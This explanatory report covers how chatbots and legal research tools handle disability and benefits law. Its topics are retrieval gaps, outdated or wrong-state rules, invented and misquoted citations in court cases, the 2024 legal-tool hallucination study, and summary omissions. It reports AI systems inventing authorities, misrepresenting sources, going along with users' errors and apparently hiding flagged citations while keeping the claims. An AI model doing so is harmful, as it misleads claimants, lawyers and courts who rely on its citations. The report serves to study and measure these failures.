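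One question in everyday wording is "my heat is about to get shut off". In the agency's wording, it becomes a question about crisis assistance from the Low Income Home Energy Assistance Program, which helps with heating bills. If the relevant passage uses the programme's full name and phrases such as "crisis assistance", BM25 has almost no words to match. Even "heat" and "heating" count as different words unless the software trims both to a common stem. Any passage that happens to contain "shut" or "heat" would then rank higher, and the model could receive five passages about other things. It might reply that it found no help with heating, and the person might reasonably conclude that none exists.

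Sapru's remedy is the word list in the table. When a question mentions "heat shut off", the software adds "low income home energy assistance" before searching, which gives BM25 several words to match. Other entries turn "welfare" into "temporary assistance for needy families" and "daycare" into "child care and development fund". Across the benchmark, the list recovered nine of the lost needs. A legal aid office could maintain such a list and see why a search went wrong.

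The benchmark is small, so each need is worth four percentage points. Sapru wrote both versions of every question, and real claimants may use more or fewer agency words than the everyday versions do. The same process produced the word list and the everyday questions, so Sapru treats the 80 percent as an upper bound. For example, an entry for "heat shut off" would not help someone who types "they're cutting off my gas on Friday".

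The small size of the collection probably makes the everyday results look too good. Five passages drawn at random from 51 would include a particular one about 10 percent of the time, but the chance would be far lower in a real benefits manual, which has thousands of passages. The most serious limit is that all three methods depend on the words in the passages. Sapru did not test learned vectors, which exist largely to deal with this problem.

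### Searching by meaning

Tests on other kinds of law suggest that learned vectors narrow the gap considerably. The most relevant test, *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026), uses 876 questions that people had sent to South Korea's fire agency, along with the rules that officials cited in reply. BM25 had a recall@10 of 23 percent, compared with 49 and 54 percent for two learned-vector models.

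*GreekBarRetrieval* (Beta, Chlapanis et al., 2026) used 283 Greek bar exam questions that describe events in everyday language. Recall@100 was 0.36 for BM25 and 0.77 for the best learned vectors. A vector model trained only on English scored 0.08, which suggests that such models are risky for any service that takes questions in several languages. *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin et al., 2026), a Canadian study, used questions about court decisions. Recall@10 was 0.19 for BM25 and 0.46 for the best learned-vector system.

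Other researchers found no such advantage. BM25 had the best average recall on Chinese court cases in *When Rules Learn* (2026). *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) reports that switching between BM25 and a small vector model changed average accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Hariri and Ho's system was 65 percent accurate with BM25 and 63 to 68 percent accurate with the learned vectors.

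The wording of the questions may explain much of this disagreement. Hariri and Ho took theirs from tables compiled by government lawyers, so the questions already used the vocabulary of the statutes and learned vectors could add little. Claimants' questions are more like the Korean ones. A benefits chatbot that uses learned vectors should therefore do much better than you would expect from Sapru's 44 percent, but it could still miss many of the needed passages, since even the better Korean system left almost half of them outside its top ten.

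A language model can also rewrite the question in legal terms before the search. In the Greek test, this raised recall@100 from 0.36 to 0.60 for BM25, and from 0.67 to 0.73 for one of the stronger vector models. This approach needs no word list, but Sapru objects that a wrong rewrite is harder to trace and explain. *LegalMALR* (2026), a study of Chinese statute search, points out that lay questions often omit the conditions that decide which law applies, so a single rewrite can miss the right provision. For example, a claimant who asks "can I do a few hours in my sister's shop?" hasn't named a benefit, so the model may have to guess. If it guessed SSI and the claimant was on SSDI, the search would find real rules for the wrong benefit.

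### Old versions of a rule

Michigan's unemployment code still contains a formula that sets the weekly benefit at 67 percent of a worker's average after-tax weekly wage, though it applies only to benefit years that began before 1 October 2000. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) asked how each state calculates weekly benefits. Their research tool, STARA, returned this formula for Michigan and, for Indiana, a method that covers only claims filed before July 2012. The researchers note that their question didn't say whether expired rules counted. Expired rules don't apply to someone who lost a job this year, but the old text matches the question about as well as the current text does.

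The version of a rule that governs a case generally depends on when the events happened, so always choosing the newest version would also cause errors. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) notes exceptions in which a newer rule applies to earlier events. If SSA reviews in 2026 whether someone earned too much in 2025, the monthly limit for 2025 applies, not the current one. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) proposes testing a legal search system by giving it a provision and a date, then checking whether it returns the text in force on that date or reports that there was none.

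Before the search begins, a date filter removes the versions of a law that don't apply. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair tested this in *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) on 312 questions about German statutes. Their software took the date from the question, discarded every version not in force on that date, and searched the rest. The table shows how often each model reached the right conclusion with the version of the software that used learned vectors.

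| Model | Rule needed | No search | Web search | Date-filtered search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Newer than the model's training | 24% | 63% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Newer than the model's training | 40% | 47% | 83% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Superseded version | 35% | 64% | 79% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Superseded version | 50% | 47% | 73% |

Many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, so a model could get some right by luck, but the gains from filtering are still large. General web search was a poor substitute for filtering. It did markedly worse on questions set before late 2014 than on later ones, probably because search engines favour current pages. Search engines can also favour outdated pages if they are popular. Chae and colleagues describe commercial search engines that put South Korea's old fire code first because people had clicked on it for years.

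The models in the table are no longer current, but newer models also can't have learned rule changes made after their training. The harder problem for benefits is getting the date. Every German question about a superseded rule included a date, but a claimant may just write "they stopped my money, can they do that?" A chatbot would have to ask for the date or read it from the decision letter. The collection also needs a start and end date for every version of a rule. Prior and colleagues had to rely on a privately run website, because Germany has no official machine-readable archive of past statutes.

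### The wrong state or nation

Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, has different income limits in different states. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, asked two models for three of these limits in every state and the District of Columbia, without letting them search. Feng asked each of the 153 questions twice. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Louisiana's limit for pregnancy coverage as 259 percent of the federal poverty level, which is Maryland's limit. It gave the same wrong-state figure both times on 25 questions, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 10.

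Some answers that look like another state's figure are old figures from the right state. Claude's answer of 41 percent for parents in Oklahoma matches Iowa's current standard, but it also matches Oklahoma's standard from 2018. Before Feng checked for this, the counts were 47 and 37. Using another state's figure and using an outdated one need different fixes, because a filter that admits only Oklahoma's documents could still let in the 2018 figure.

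Feng tested what models remember without search, so the results show what a model may fall back on when a search fails. A search can return the wrong state's rule, because states often copy the same federal wording and a passage cut from the middle of a code may not name its state. A place filter labels every passage with its state or nation and searches only the relevant ones. Developers can also build a separate assistant for each place. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) describes a SNAP assistant that relied on Indiana's policy manual and had instructions to tell users so at the start. That notice would let someone in Ohio see that the answers might not apply.

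A place filter must keep the rules that apply everywhere. In Britain, it must also separate the PIP rules from those for Scotland's Adult Disability Payment. It cannot find unpublished rules. In Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench*, a test of SNAP guidance, a simulated client asked how long leftover benefits stay on a card in Missouri after eligibility ends. Federal rules let a state remove them either after 274 days without card use or 274 days after each deposit. Missouri counts from the deposit, according to the test's notes, but the model could not confirm this because the state keeps its policy memos behind a password. The model told the client that it didn't know and advised spending each deposit within nine months, which is safe under both options.

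### Exceptions and definitions in other passages

A worker asks whether she must repay unemployment benefits that the state overpaid by mistake. The general rule on repayment closely matches her question. But in many states the agency can waive the debt if it made the mistake or if repayment would cause hardship, and that exception may be in a different section with different wording. Experts also miss such exceptions. Afane and colleagues compared STARA's findings with an official survey that government lawyers spend six months compiling. STARA had 135 correct findings that the survey had left out, and the largest share of them were overpayment waivers.

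STARA does well partly because it attaches the relevant definitions, cross-referenced provisions and headings to each provision before a model assesses it. STARA answered 83 percent of questions correctly when marked against the official survey, and 92 percent after the researchers corrected the survey's omissions. Against the uncorrected survey, the multi-state research tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis scored 58 and 64 percent.

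STARA still missed some rules because the researchers first filtered the codes by keyword to save computing time, which removed some provisions with unusual wording. They also searched only statutes, but Utah, Oregon and Nevada set their rules on looking for part-time work in regulations or policy documents.

Definitions cause a similar problem. Suppose a PIP claimant asks whether she can score points for preparing food if she can heat a ready meal. The scoring table refers to a "simple meal", but the definition, which requires fresh ingredients, is in another part of the regulations. If the search returns only the table, the model has to rely on its training or on the ordinary meaning of "simple meal", and it could wrongly tell her that she scores nothing. Better word matching would not reliably help, because her question doesn't closely resemble either passage, and the two are linked by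 a cross-reference.

Software can follow such links. Chae and colleagues ranked passages higher when the top results cited them. This modestly improved recall@10, from 49 to 53 percent with one vector model and from 54 to 55 percent with the other.

They also tested what happens when the linked passage is missing. Each of 3,395 multiple-choice questions needed two linked passages, but the models received only the first and an option to say the question could not be answered. GPT-4o chose that option 72 percent of the time. Four other models chose it 43 to 54 percent of the time and guessed on the rest. Extra training on legal texts made two of them more accurate when they had both passages, but more likely to guess when one was missing. All five models are now old, and the model in the Missouri example handled a missing rule much better.

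### What clarifying questions can do

Date and place filters only work if the chatbot has both details. It can get them through a follow-up question, as GOV.UK Chat does when a user's question is ambiguous. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) introduces a benchmark in which a model must determine whether someone is eligible for benefits using as few questions as possible. Many programmes use the same facts, such as age and income, so one answer can be used in several eligibility decisions.

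Vals AI compared how much conversation and web search help models in SNAP scenarios covering all 50 states. Policy experts approved about seven marking criteria for each scenario. On average, models met 28 percent of the criteria when they answered at once without searching. Web search alone raised this to 33 percent, conversation alone to 53 percent, and the two together to 58 percent. By October 2026, the best model reached 77 percent with both.

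Follow-up questions may matter far more than search, as Vals AI concludes, but its test probably exaggerates the difference. Another model played the client, and in the published Missouri example its instructions listed points that a good answer should cover. Its follow-up questions covered some of those points, including which of the two options Missouri uses. A real client who has never heard of those options wouldn't know to ask. A longer conversation also gives the tested model more chances to meet the criteria, whoever asks the questions.

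Clarifying questions also depend on what the search has found. A chatbot is unlikely to ask the overpaid worker whose mistake it was unless it has found the waiver or learned about it in training. A safer design would search for the general rule, follow its links to exceptions and definitions, ask about the conditions it finds there, and search again using the worker's answers.

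## Whether a cited source exists and supports the claim

Chatbots that search for a rule usually cite the pages they found, and others will often give a source if asked. A citation lets a claimant or adviser check an answer without already knowing the law, if the source is real and supports the claim.

### Four ways a citation can fail

Suppose the packer in Ohio wants to argue that her old telephone job shouldn't count against her, because SSA now looks back only five years. She asks a chatbot for a legal source to cite in her appeal. The citation could fail in four ways.

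- An invented source does not exist. The chatbot might give her the number of a ruling that SSA never issued.
- A false quotation carries the name of a real source that doesn't contain those words. The ruling is genuine, but nobody at SSA wrote the sentence in quotation marks.
- An unsupported point has a real source that concerns something else or contradicts it. The chatbot might cite the limit on current earnings at step one, which has nothing to do with past jobs.
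- An outdated authority once supported the point, but a later rule or decision has replaced it. The old text on fifteen years of past work is real and easy to quote accurately, and it no longer applies.

A claim may be true even if the source cited for it doesn't exist. SSA looks back only five years, so a letter that cited an invented ruling number for that rule would state the law correctly but fail a citation check. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes a stricter test of whether the authority supports the claim in that jurisdiction, on that date and before that court or tribunal. A real, current decision from the wrong state could fail this test.

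### The 19 citations in Ms Mavy's appeal

Argelia Mavy sued SSA in the US District Court for the District of Arizona in February 2025, and her lawyer filed the opening brief in May. The judge looked up the brief's citations and put the results in a table in *Mavy v. Commissioner of Social Security Administration* (2025). The 19 citations are sorted below by type of failure.

| Result of the court's check | Citations | Decisions cited |
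|---|---|---|
| Invented source | 3 | Hobbs, Brown v. Colvin, Wofford |
| False quotation, in whole or part | 5 | Revels (twice), Garrison, Lingenfelter, Lubin |
| Unsupported point | 4, arguably 5 | Garrison, Barrett, Orn, Trevizo, arguably Brink |
| Outdated authority | None identified | |
| Sound, or nearly so | 6 | Revels, Benecke, Celaya, Brown-Hunter, Smolen (wrong page), Garrison (arguable) |

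By the court's own count, between five and seven of the citations held up.

The three invented decisions looked authentic because each had a docket number, a Westlaw number, a date and the initials of a real judge of the same court. Some of the false quotations were used to support correct points. The brief quoted the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arizona, as calling fibromyalgia symptoms "entirely subjective" in Revels. Revels doesn't contain the quotation, but the judge accepted that the point was generally correct, so an honest paraphrase would have been fine. Barrett didn't support the brief's claim at all. The brief said a court sent the case back because the judge below had not properly assessed how obesity affected the claimant's fibromyalgia and disc disease, but Barrett mentions none of those conditions and comes from a different appeals court.

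The outdated row is empty, but one citation may belong there. The government's lawyers objected to only one citation in the brief, the first one to Revels, arguing that the decision relied on earlier regulations. The judge had marked that citation as real and correctly quoted, which shows that a citation can pass both checks and still be open to challenge. The judge did not rule on the objection.

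The court made no finding that anyone had used AI. Ms Mavy's lawyer never admitted it, and she said the contract attorney who wrote the draft hadn't either. But she described the three missing decisions as likely AI fabrications, and the judge wrote that they had all the markings of AI fabrication. The judge did not need to decide whether AI was responsible, because false citations break the court's rules whatever produced them. *Mavy* therefore illustrates the failures well but is weaker evidence of how often language models cause them.

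### How the errors reached the court

The firm had a procedure that should have caught this. A supervising attorney was supposed to review each brief and spot-check its authorities, and the firm's owner was then supposed to review and sign it. The firm had also sent the contract attorney a New Mexico federal court's warning about AI and nonexistent cases. The supervising attorney evidently read the draft, because she called its arguments "great" and pointed out weak analysis of the medical opinions. The owner replied that the brief was late. The US District Court for the District of Arizona concluded that the supervising attorney had not followed the procedure and that the owner had not reviewed the citations.

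Reading a few of the cited decisions would probably have exposed the problems in this brief. If a reviewer had read three of the 19 at random, the chance of picking three sound citations would have been only about 4 percent, even if seven of the 19 were sound. A reviewer who only confirmed that the three decisions existed would have had about a 58 percent chance of missing every invented one. Spot checks are also much less likely to find a problem in a brief with fewer bad citations. If just one citation in 19 is bad, three random checks will miss it 84 percent of the time.

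The owner also missed errors on her second check. After the judge demanded an explanation, the owner submitted a table of corrections based on what she called a thorough review. The table included all three invented decisions but left out two false quotations from Revels, an unsupported use of Garrison and the wrong page number for Smolen. Invented decisions are the easiest of these errors to find because a search for them returns nothing. Finding the others requires reading the cited decisions.

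The government's lawyers had not raised any of these errors in their reply, and the judge could not see why, particularly for the decisions that did not exist. If the judge had not looked up the citations, the errors might have stayed in the case.

The judge struck out the brief, removed the owner from the case and revoked her permission to appear there as an out-of-state lawyer. The owner had to write to the three judges whose initials were on the invented decisions and send the order to every judge in every case she was handling. A copy also went to her state's bar association. The judge imposed no fine but refused her request to file a corrected brief. The judge agreed with an Alabama court that if real decisions turn out to support the same points, the lawyers have merely been lucky.

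Ms Mavy lost her lawyer and her brief, but the judge decided that dismissing her case would be too harsh. Ms Mavy had 45 days from receiving the order to find a new lawyer or tell the court that she would represent herself, and the judge directed her to the order's last two pages, which explained this. Five and a half months after she sued, no judge had considered whether SSA had decided her claim correctly.

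### Three invented decisions before a tax tribunal

Marc Gunnarsson, a British web developer, had no lawyer. During the pandemic he received two payments totalling £12,918 from a scheme for self-employed people. HMRC, the UK tax authority, later demanded the money back because he had been working through his own limited company. A first tribunal let him keep one payment because he had honestly believed he qualified, and HMRC appealed.

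The day before the hearing, Mr Gunnarsson sent in a written argument that cited three earlier tribunal decisions, according to the Upper Tribunal's *HMRC v Gunnarsson* (2025). The decisions closely fitted his case. In one, the tribunal had supposedly found HMRC's guidance unclear, and in another it had supposedly accepted that a claimant reasonably relied on an accountant. HMRC searched public databases and its own and found that none of the three existed. Mr Gunnarsson removed them the same day and told the tribunal at the hearing that he had used AI software.

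The tribunal did not consider him highly culpable because he had no legal training, did not owe the duties of a professional representative, was short of time and may not have understood that the material was fictitious. It imposed no sanction but stressed that people without lawyers are still responsible for the accuracy of what they submit. *Use of AI criticised in tax case* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, warns that later parties may be treated less leniently. It also names two other tax cases involving fictitious sources, one from 2023.

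Mr Gunnarsson lost because the scheme covered only people who traded on their own account, and an honest belief could not change that. He had to repay the full sum with interest, but HMRC never sought penalties. A genuine decision from 2022 had already gone against a fitness coach who worked through a company, and the Upper Tribunal endorsed its reasoning. If his software had found that decision, he might have seen how weak his case was. Invented authorities that support a claimant's case can encourage them to pursue it when they are likely to lose.

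### Why searching removes invented sources first

A language model can invent a court decision because citations follow a pattern. It can easily produce names, a docket number, a court and a date in the right form, whether or not they belong together.

With retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the model can copy a citation from a document that the search returned. Other software can then look up each citation in the document collection and remove any without a match. Software can also check a quotation by searching the source for the exact words, if the developers have built in that step.

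Checking that a source supports a claim is much harder than checking that it exists, because it requires understanding the source. A court decision typically recounts what each side argued and what other courts have held before it states the court's own conclusion. A model that takes a sentence from the wrong part can attribute the losing argument to the court. Checking whether an authority is still in force often requires a different document, such as a later decision, which the search may not have returned.

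The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a ruling in a criminal appeal, fits this pattern. A defence lawyer's office had used CoCounsel, an AI product from Westlaw, to draft a brief. The judges confirmed that the disputed citations referred to real authorities, but three quotations did not appear in the sources named for them, and the brief misrepresented two decisions. It said that one of these had reversed a longer sentence, when the court had upheld it. The lawyer had spent six hours working on the draft, but he accepted that the AI had produced the false quotations. This one case shows that a brief can cite real sources and still misquote or misrepresent them, but not how often that happens.

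### The 2024 test of legal research tools

The best-known measurement of these failures is already two years old. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), first released as a preprint in 2024, tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, two tools from Thomson Reuters, and GPT-4 without search. Its 202 questions covered general legal research, differences between places and times, false premises and simple facts about cases. The researchers registered the questions publicly in March 2024, before the test, so that they could not select questions afterwards to make a tool look bad.

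The researchers then marked every response by hand. They counted a response as correct if it was factually right and relevant, and a correct response as grounded if its main claims cited legal documents that validly supported them. For example, if someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, a "yes" that cites Obergefell v. Hodges is grounded. The same answer is "misgrounded" if it cites Miranda v. Arizona, a case about police questioning, and "ungrounded" if it cites no source. The researchers treated ungrounded responses as incomplete.

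They counted a response as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. This definition covers all four citation failures, because they marked a citation to an overruled decision as misgrounded. But they counted a partial answer as correct, so a response that left out an important exception could have passed.

Lexis+ AI hallucinated on 17 percent of the questions and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on 33 percent. Ask Practical Law AI, the other Thomson Reuters tool, hallucinated on just over one in six and gave incomplete responses to 62 percent. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4. The hallucination rates include both false statements and bad citations, and one error is enough for an answer to count, however long it is. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's averaged 219, which may explain part of the gap between them. The researchers chose difficult questions and did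 not intend the rates to describe lawyers' everyday use.

The table shows how often each type of error contributed to the hallucinated responses. The columns add up to more than 100 because some responses had several causes.

| Contributing cause (% of hallucinated responses) | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the most relevant sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
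| Source did not apply, for example because it was overruled or from the wrong place | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Error of reasoning or fact | 28 | 61 | 49 |
| Tool went along with the user's mistake | 6 | 0 | 3 |

Westlaw's tool often retrieved relevant material but misstated what it said, and several times gave the opposite of what a court had decided, so better search alone would not have fixed the tool. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) reported the same problem with both companies' tools. For example, a tool asked about temporary insanity in Missouri might describe a split between courts and cite a case that doesn't support the description.

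The tools also relied on outdated authorities. Lexis+ AI presented a California decision on vehicle searches as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it as support. Ask Practical Law AI applied an abolished standard to abortion cases, although all three articles it cited discussed the reversal, and one mentioned it in the title. Readers could check those answers against the cited sources, but Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software hid citations it had flagged as bad law but left in the sentences based on them. If so, readers would have no link to follow for the claims most likely to be wrong.

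### What the vendors said

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's research tool and covered only Ask Practical Law AI, which draws on how-to guides and checklists. Thomson Reuters objected, reasonably, that this product was not meant for researching primary law and would understandably do badly at it, according to LawNext, a legal technology site. The researchers replied that they had asked for the Westlaw tool three times and been refused. Thomson Reuters then gave them access. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports that the Westlaw tool hallucinated about twice as often as its competitor.

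LexisNexis' chief product officer objected to LawNext that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than the company did, and said its own analysis found a much lower rate. The company promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations", meaning that a user could click through to a real document. That promise covers invented sources but not the other three failures, so LexisNexis and the researchers could both be right. LexisNexis also pointed out that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, after the test. It still advertised the first version's results in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, though it acknowledged there that the comparison was not truly head-to-head.

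The best reason for caution about the figures is now their age. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study did not cover the companies' newer products, CoCounsel and Protégé. Thomson Reuters has said that its internal tests found lower rates than the study did. An adviser choosing a product today cannot rely on a figure from 2024, and unpublished company tests are a poor substitute.

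### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No independent test from these two years appears to measure the four failures in disability benefits law. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a review of research on legal AI, describes a small literature on invented claims in general chatbots, errors in commercial research tools, law professors' preferences and citation checking. None of those categories is about benefits. The nearest evidence concerns unemployment insurance, where Hariri and Ho's models sometimes cited the wrong section of law even when the search had found the right one. The scores from Afane and colleagues measure only whether tools found the right state rules.

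Tests on other areas of law suggest that invented sources have become rarer but still occur. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or the name and reference belonged to different cases. The share of hallucinated citations fell from around 25 percent for early models to 1.23 percent for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57 percent for GPT-5.1.

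If errors were independent, a brief with 19 citations would have about a one-in-five chance of containing at least one such error at the lower rate, and almost a three-in-four chance at the higher rate. Newer models also cited more cases per document and chose less famous ones, which take longer to check. GPT-5.1 is no longer current, so the higher rate may not apply to today's chatbots, but the rise shows that a newer model is not necessarily better at this.

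Liu and colleagues also planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked models to find them. GPT-5, with access to legal search tools, caught 95 percent of the altered quotations, 83 percent of the misrepresented decisions and 53 percent of the wrong page numbers. Its overall scores imply that more than half of its warnings were false alarms. The test had no category for outdated authorities, so it does not show how well a model would notice that a real, accurately described decision is no longer good law.

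Court records suggest that citing real sources for points they don't support is a large part of the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the 2,203, someone had cited a real authority in this way. The true share may be higher, since a judge can discover an invented case with a quick search but has to read a real one to see that it doesn't support the point.

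Demir also tested what models do when the right authority is missing. The test used 5,314 passages from US court opinions, each citing a case whose holding (the point it decided) was blanked out. Models had to choose the missing holding from five options or answer "none of these". In 1,670 passages, Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the right answer. Six language models still chose a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those passages. They were mostly cheaper models on low reasoning settings, and stronger ones might do better. But missing authority is common in benefits research, where a search can easily return five passages that resemble the question and miss the one that answers it.

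A more cautious system more often rejects every option when the right holding is among them. Demir tried four "decision models", which give a probability for each option and write no text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly chose a holding in 30 percent of the altered passages, but it also answered "none of these" in 26 percent of the passages where the right holding was there. The six language models did that less than 8 percent of the time. For someone preparing an appeal, missing the right holding is usually less harmful than choosing a wrong one. If a tool wrongly reports that it found no authority, the claimant or adviser has to search again, whereas a wrong authority can go into the appeal, and the judge may be the one who finds the mistake.

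## Summarising rules, decision letters and medical records

Claimants often ask a chatbot to explain a document they already have. They don't need a search to find the right source, but the chatbot's summary can still mislead them.

Suppose DWP refuses a PIP claim in a letter that gives the claimant two points each for preparing food, washing and dressing. She asks a chatbot for the main point, and it replies that she scored six points for daily living and needed eight. The reply is correct, but it leaves out that her two points for preparing food were for needing an aid. If she can't cook without her daughter's help, she should score four points for that activity, which would bring her total to eight and give her good reason to ask for a mandatory reconsideration.

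A faithful summary adds nothing false and omits nothing that would change the reader's decision. The chatbot's reply added nothing false, but it left out information that would have changed the reader's decision.

### Why omissions are harder to measure

To look for false additions, a checker searches the document for a passage that supports each statement in the summary. A ten-sentence summary needs about ten checks, and two careful people will usually agree on the results. To look for omissions, the checker has to read the whole document, which may run to 1,000 pages, and judge which missing facts matter.

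Which details a summary needs to keep depends on the reader. Someone deciding whether to challenge a PIP decision needs the score for each activity, but a relative who only wants to know whether the claimant won does not. A summary could keep 99 facts out of 100 and drop the only one that would have changed the decision, so counting the facts it keeps is not enough. A more direct way to test a summary is to give some decision-makers the full file and others only the summary, then compare their decisions. This takes much longer, and it only shows whether the summary is good enough for that one decision.

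### Frequency, dates and help in a PIP appeal

Disability evidence is hard to shorten safely because a claim often depends on a qualifying phrase. The Upper Tribunal's *YC v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2026) contains several examples. As far as the judgment shows, any misreadings were made by people without AI. Mrs YC claimed PIP in July 2023, mainly because of anxiety and depression. DWP refused her claim in August, and she appealed to the First-tier Tribunal.

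She told that tribunal that she used to go out alone about once a week. If a summary shortened this to "goes out alone", it would suggest she could do so whenever she liked, although a PIP descriptor must normally apply on more than half of days. A summary can also leave out bad days. If the packer in Ohio can use her hands on three days a week and can't hold a cup on the other four, "grips objects with some pain" doesn't describe any of her days.

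Dates matter too, because the tribunal was considering Mrs YC's health at the time of DWP's decision. Her lung disease, COPD, reached grade 3 about six months later. A summary that listed "COPD, grade 3" without a date would overstate her difficulties at the time of the decision, but leaving out the later grade would hide a decline that might support a new claim.

Her records also conflicted. Shortly before DWP's decision, she had refused her antidepressants because she thought they weren't working, though her GP persuaded her to continue. Yet she told the nurse who assessed her by telephone that her medication was effective. A summary that included only one of these accounts would hide the conflict. A summary can also hide a disagreement between doctors. If one doctor thinks the packer can stand for six hours a day and another thinks two, a model asked how long she can stand might give only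 one figure, and her adviser wouldn't know to ask which doctor had examined her more recently.

The tribunal itself had difficulty with the evidence about help from other people. A GP had written that Mrs YC "lives with partner although he works a lot. Little support around". The tribunal restated this as a finding that she spent much of her time alone, with little support, while her partner was at work. It relied on that finding to reject her evidence that she needed him to prompt her to eat and carry out other daily activities. She received four of the eight daily living points she needed.

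The GP did not record how she managed while her partner was at work. It is reasonable to infer that she was often alone, because he worked a lot, but he could still have prompted her before and after work. "Little support" could equally mean that she went without help she needed. The tribunal's version left out that possibility, which was the one that favoured her.

The Upper Tribunal judge pointed out what the GP had actually written, but she allowed the appeal for a different reason. Mrs YC had said her local shop was five doors away. The tribunal looked on Google Maps, decided the shop was 0.3 miles away and treated her answer as an exaggeration. It had identified the wrong shop, and the right one was 130 metres away. The judge found that the tribunal had not given Mrs YC or her representative a chance to respond to the map evidence. Because the mistake had influenced the tribunal's whole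 view of Mrs YC's honesty, a new panel must rehear the case.

The judge made a small slip of her own when she converted 0.3 miles to 536 metres. That is the figure for a third of a mile, which she had searched for, and 0.3 miles is about 483 metres. The slip didn't affect the result, but it shows that even a careful reader can change a figure when restating it.

### Turning SNAP and Medicaid rules into summaries and code

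Policy manuals are public, so researchers can compare a model's summary with the original. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (Kennan, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes four experiments with the rules for SNAP and Medicaid in seven US states. "Rules as code" means publishing official rules in a form that software can apply. The team ran the experiments between June 2024 and February 2025 with GPT-4o and the web versions of ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and Gemini (then running Gemini 1.5 Flash). All these models are now several generations old.

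In the first experiment, the models answered questions without any policy documents, and two people rated the answers from 1 to 5. Answers to questions about everything that determines eligibility, such as "Who is eligible for Medicaid in Texas?", averaged 2.0 for completeness. Answers about a single condition, such as the income limit, averaged 3.1. The scores for being current and specific to the state were almost the same, at 4.2 and 4.1. A claimant would probably have got more detail by asking about one condition at a time, if she knew which ones to ask about.

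In the second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o access to each state's official manual through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They used 19 prompts for each of 12 combinations of state and programme, which produced 228 responses. The table shows the average scores out of 5.

| State | SNAP accuracy | SNAP completeness | Medicaid accuracy | Medicaid completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
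| Alaska | 4.84 | 3.00 | Not tested | Not tested |
| California | 4.16 | 3.16 | 5.00 | 2.58 |
| Georgia | 4.26 | 1.74 | 4.63 | 2.26 |
| Michigan | 4.32 | 1.95 | 4.53 | 2.95 |
| Oklahoma | Not tested | Not tested | 4.58 | 2.32 |
| Pennsylvania | 4.68 | 2.47 | 4.32 | 2.58 |
| Texas | 4.21 | 2.32 | 4.58 | 2.95 |

Accuracy averaged about 4.5 and completeness about 2.5. On the researchers' scale, a completeness score of 3 means the answer contains about half of what the prompt asked for. The responses often left out details needed to understand eligibility and instead included administrative matters such as application timelines.

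Poor search probably explains some of these omissions. The model received only the passages most similar to the prompt, which are a poor basis for summarising hundreds of pages. When the researchers asked who was eligible for SNAP in Georgia, the model listed an age range of 53 to 59 and voluntary enrolment in a work programme. It had apparently presented the rules for one small group as the rules for everyone. A 40-year-old who believed this answer might decide not to apply for benefits. Newer models can read far more text at once, so they may avoid some of these failures.

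A manual can also be incomplete. The Texas Medicaid guide that the team used had 41 pages and linked to separate pages for the rules on income and resources, so even a perfect summary of the guide could omit the income limit a family needs to know.

The completeness scores may be unreliable. GPT-4o scored 1 for completeness when asked to summarise Pennsylvania's SNAP policy without skipping any important details, but 4 when asked to keep the summary to 500 words. One pair of answers isn't enough to show that a word limit helps, and in the CitizenQuery-UK test most models scored slightly lower when sample answers made them briefer. The markers may also have been inconsistent. As published, the answer that scored 1 covers at least as many eligibility rules as the one that scored 4, which uses some of its words for citations and the date the policy was reissued. Kennan and colleagues acknowledge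 that the two markers were not experts in state policy, which would have made it harder for them to notice missing rules.

The third experiment reduced this problem by giving GPT-4o a template with a blank for each rule, such as the income limit for a given family size. The researchers used SNAP rules from Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without the manuals, the model got every income and asset limit wrong. With them, it filled in nearly all of the template correctly. The document collection didn't include how long benefits last before renewal in Georgia, and the model filled in a wrong answer. A template makes an omission visible only if the model leaves the blank empty, and someone who knows the rules has to write the template first.

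The fourth experiment is the best evidence about summarising because it did not involve search. The researchers gave GPT-4o an excerpt from Georgia's manual on who must register for work under SNAP, after checking by hand that it contained everything needed. They tried three ways of turning the excerpt into a computer program. A short prompt produced a program that gave incorrect results. The best of the three was a detailed prompt, which produced a partly correct program.

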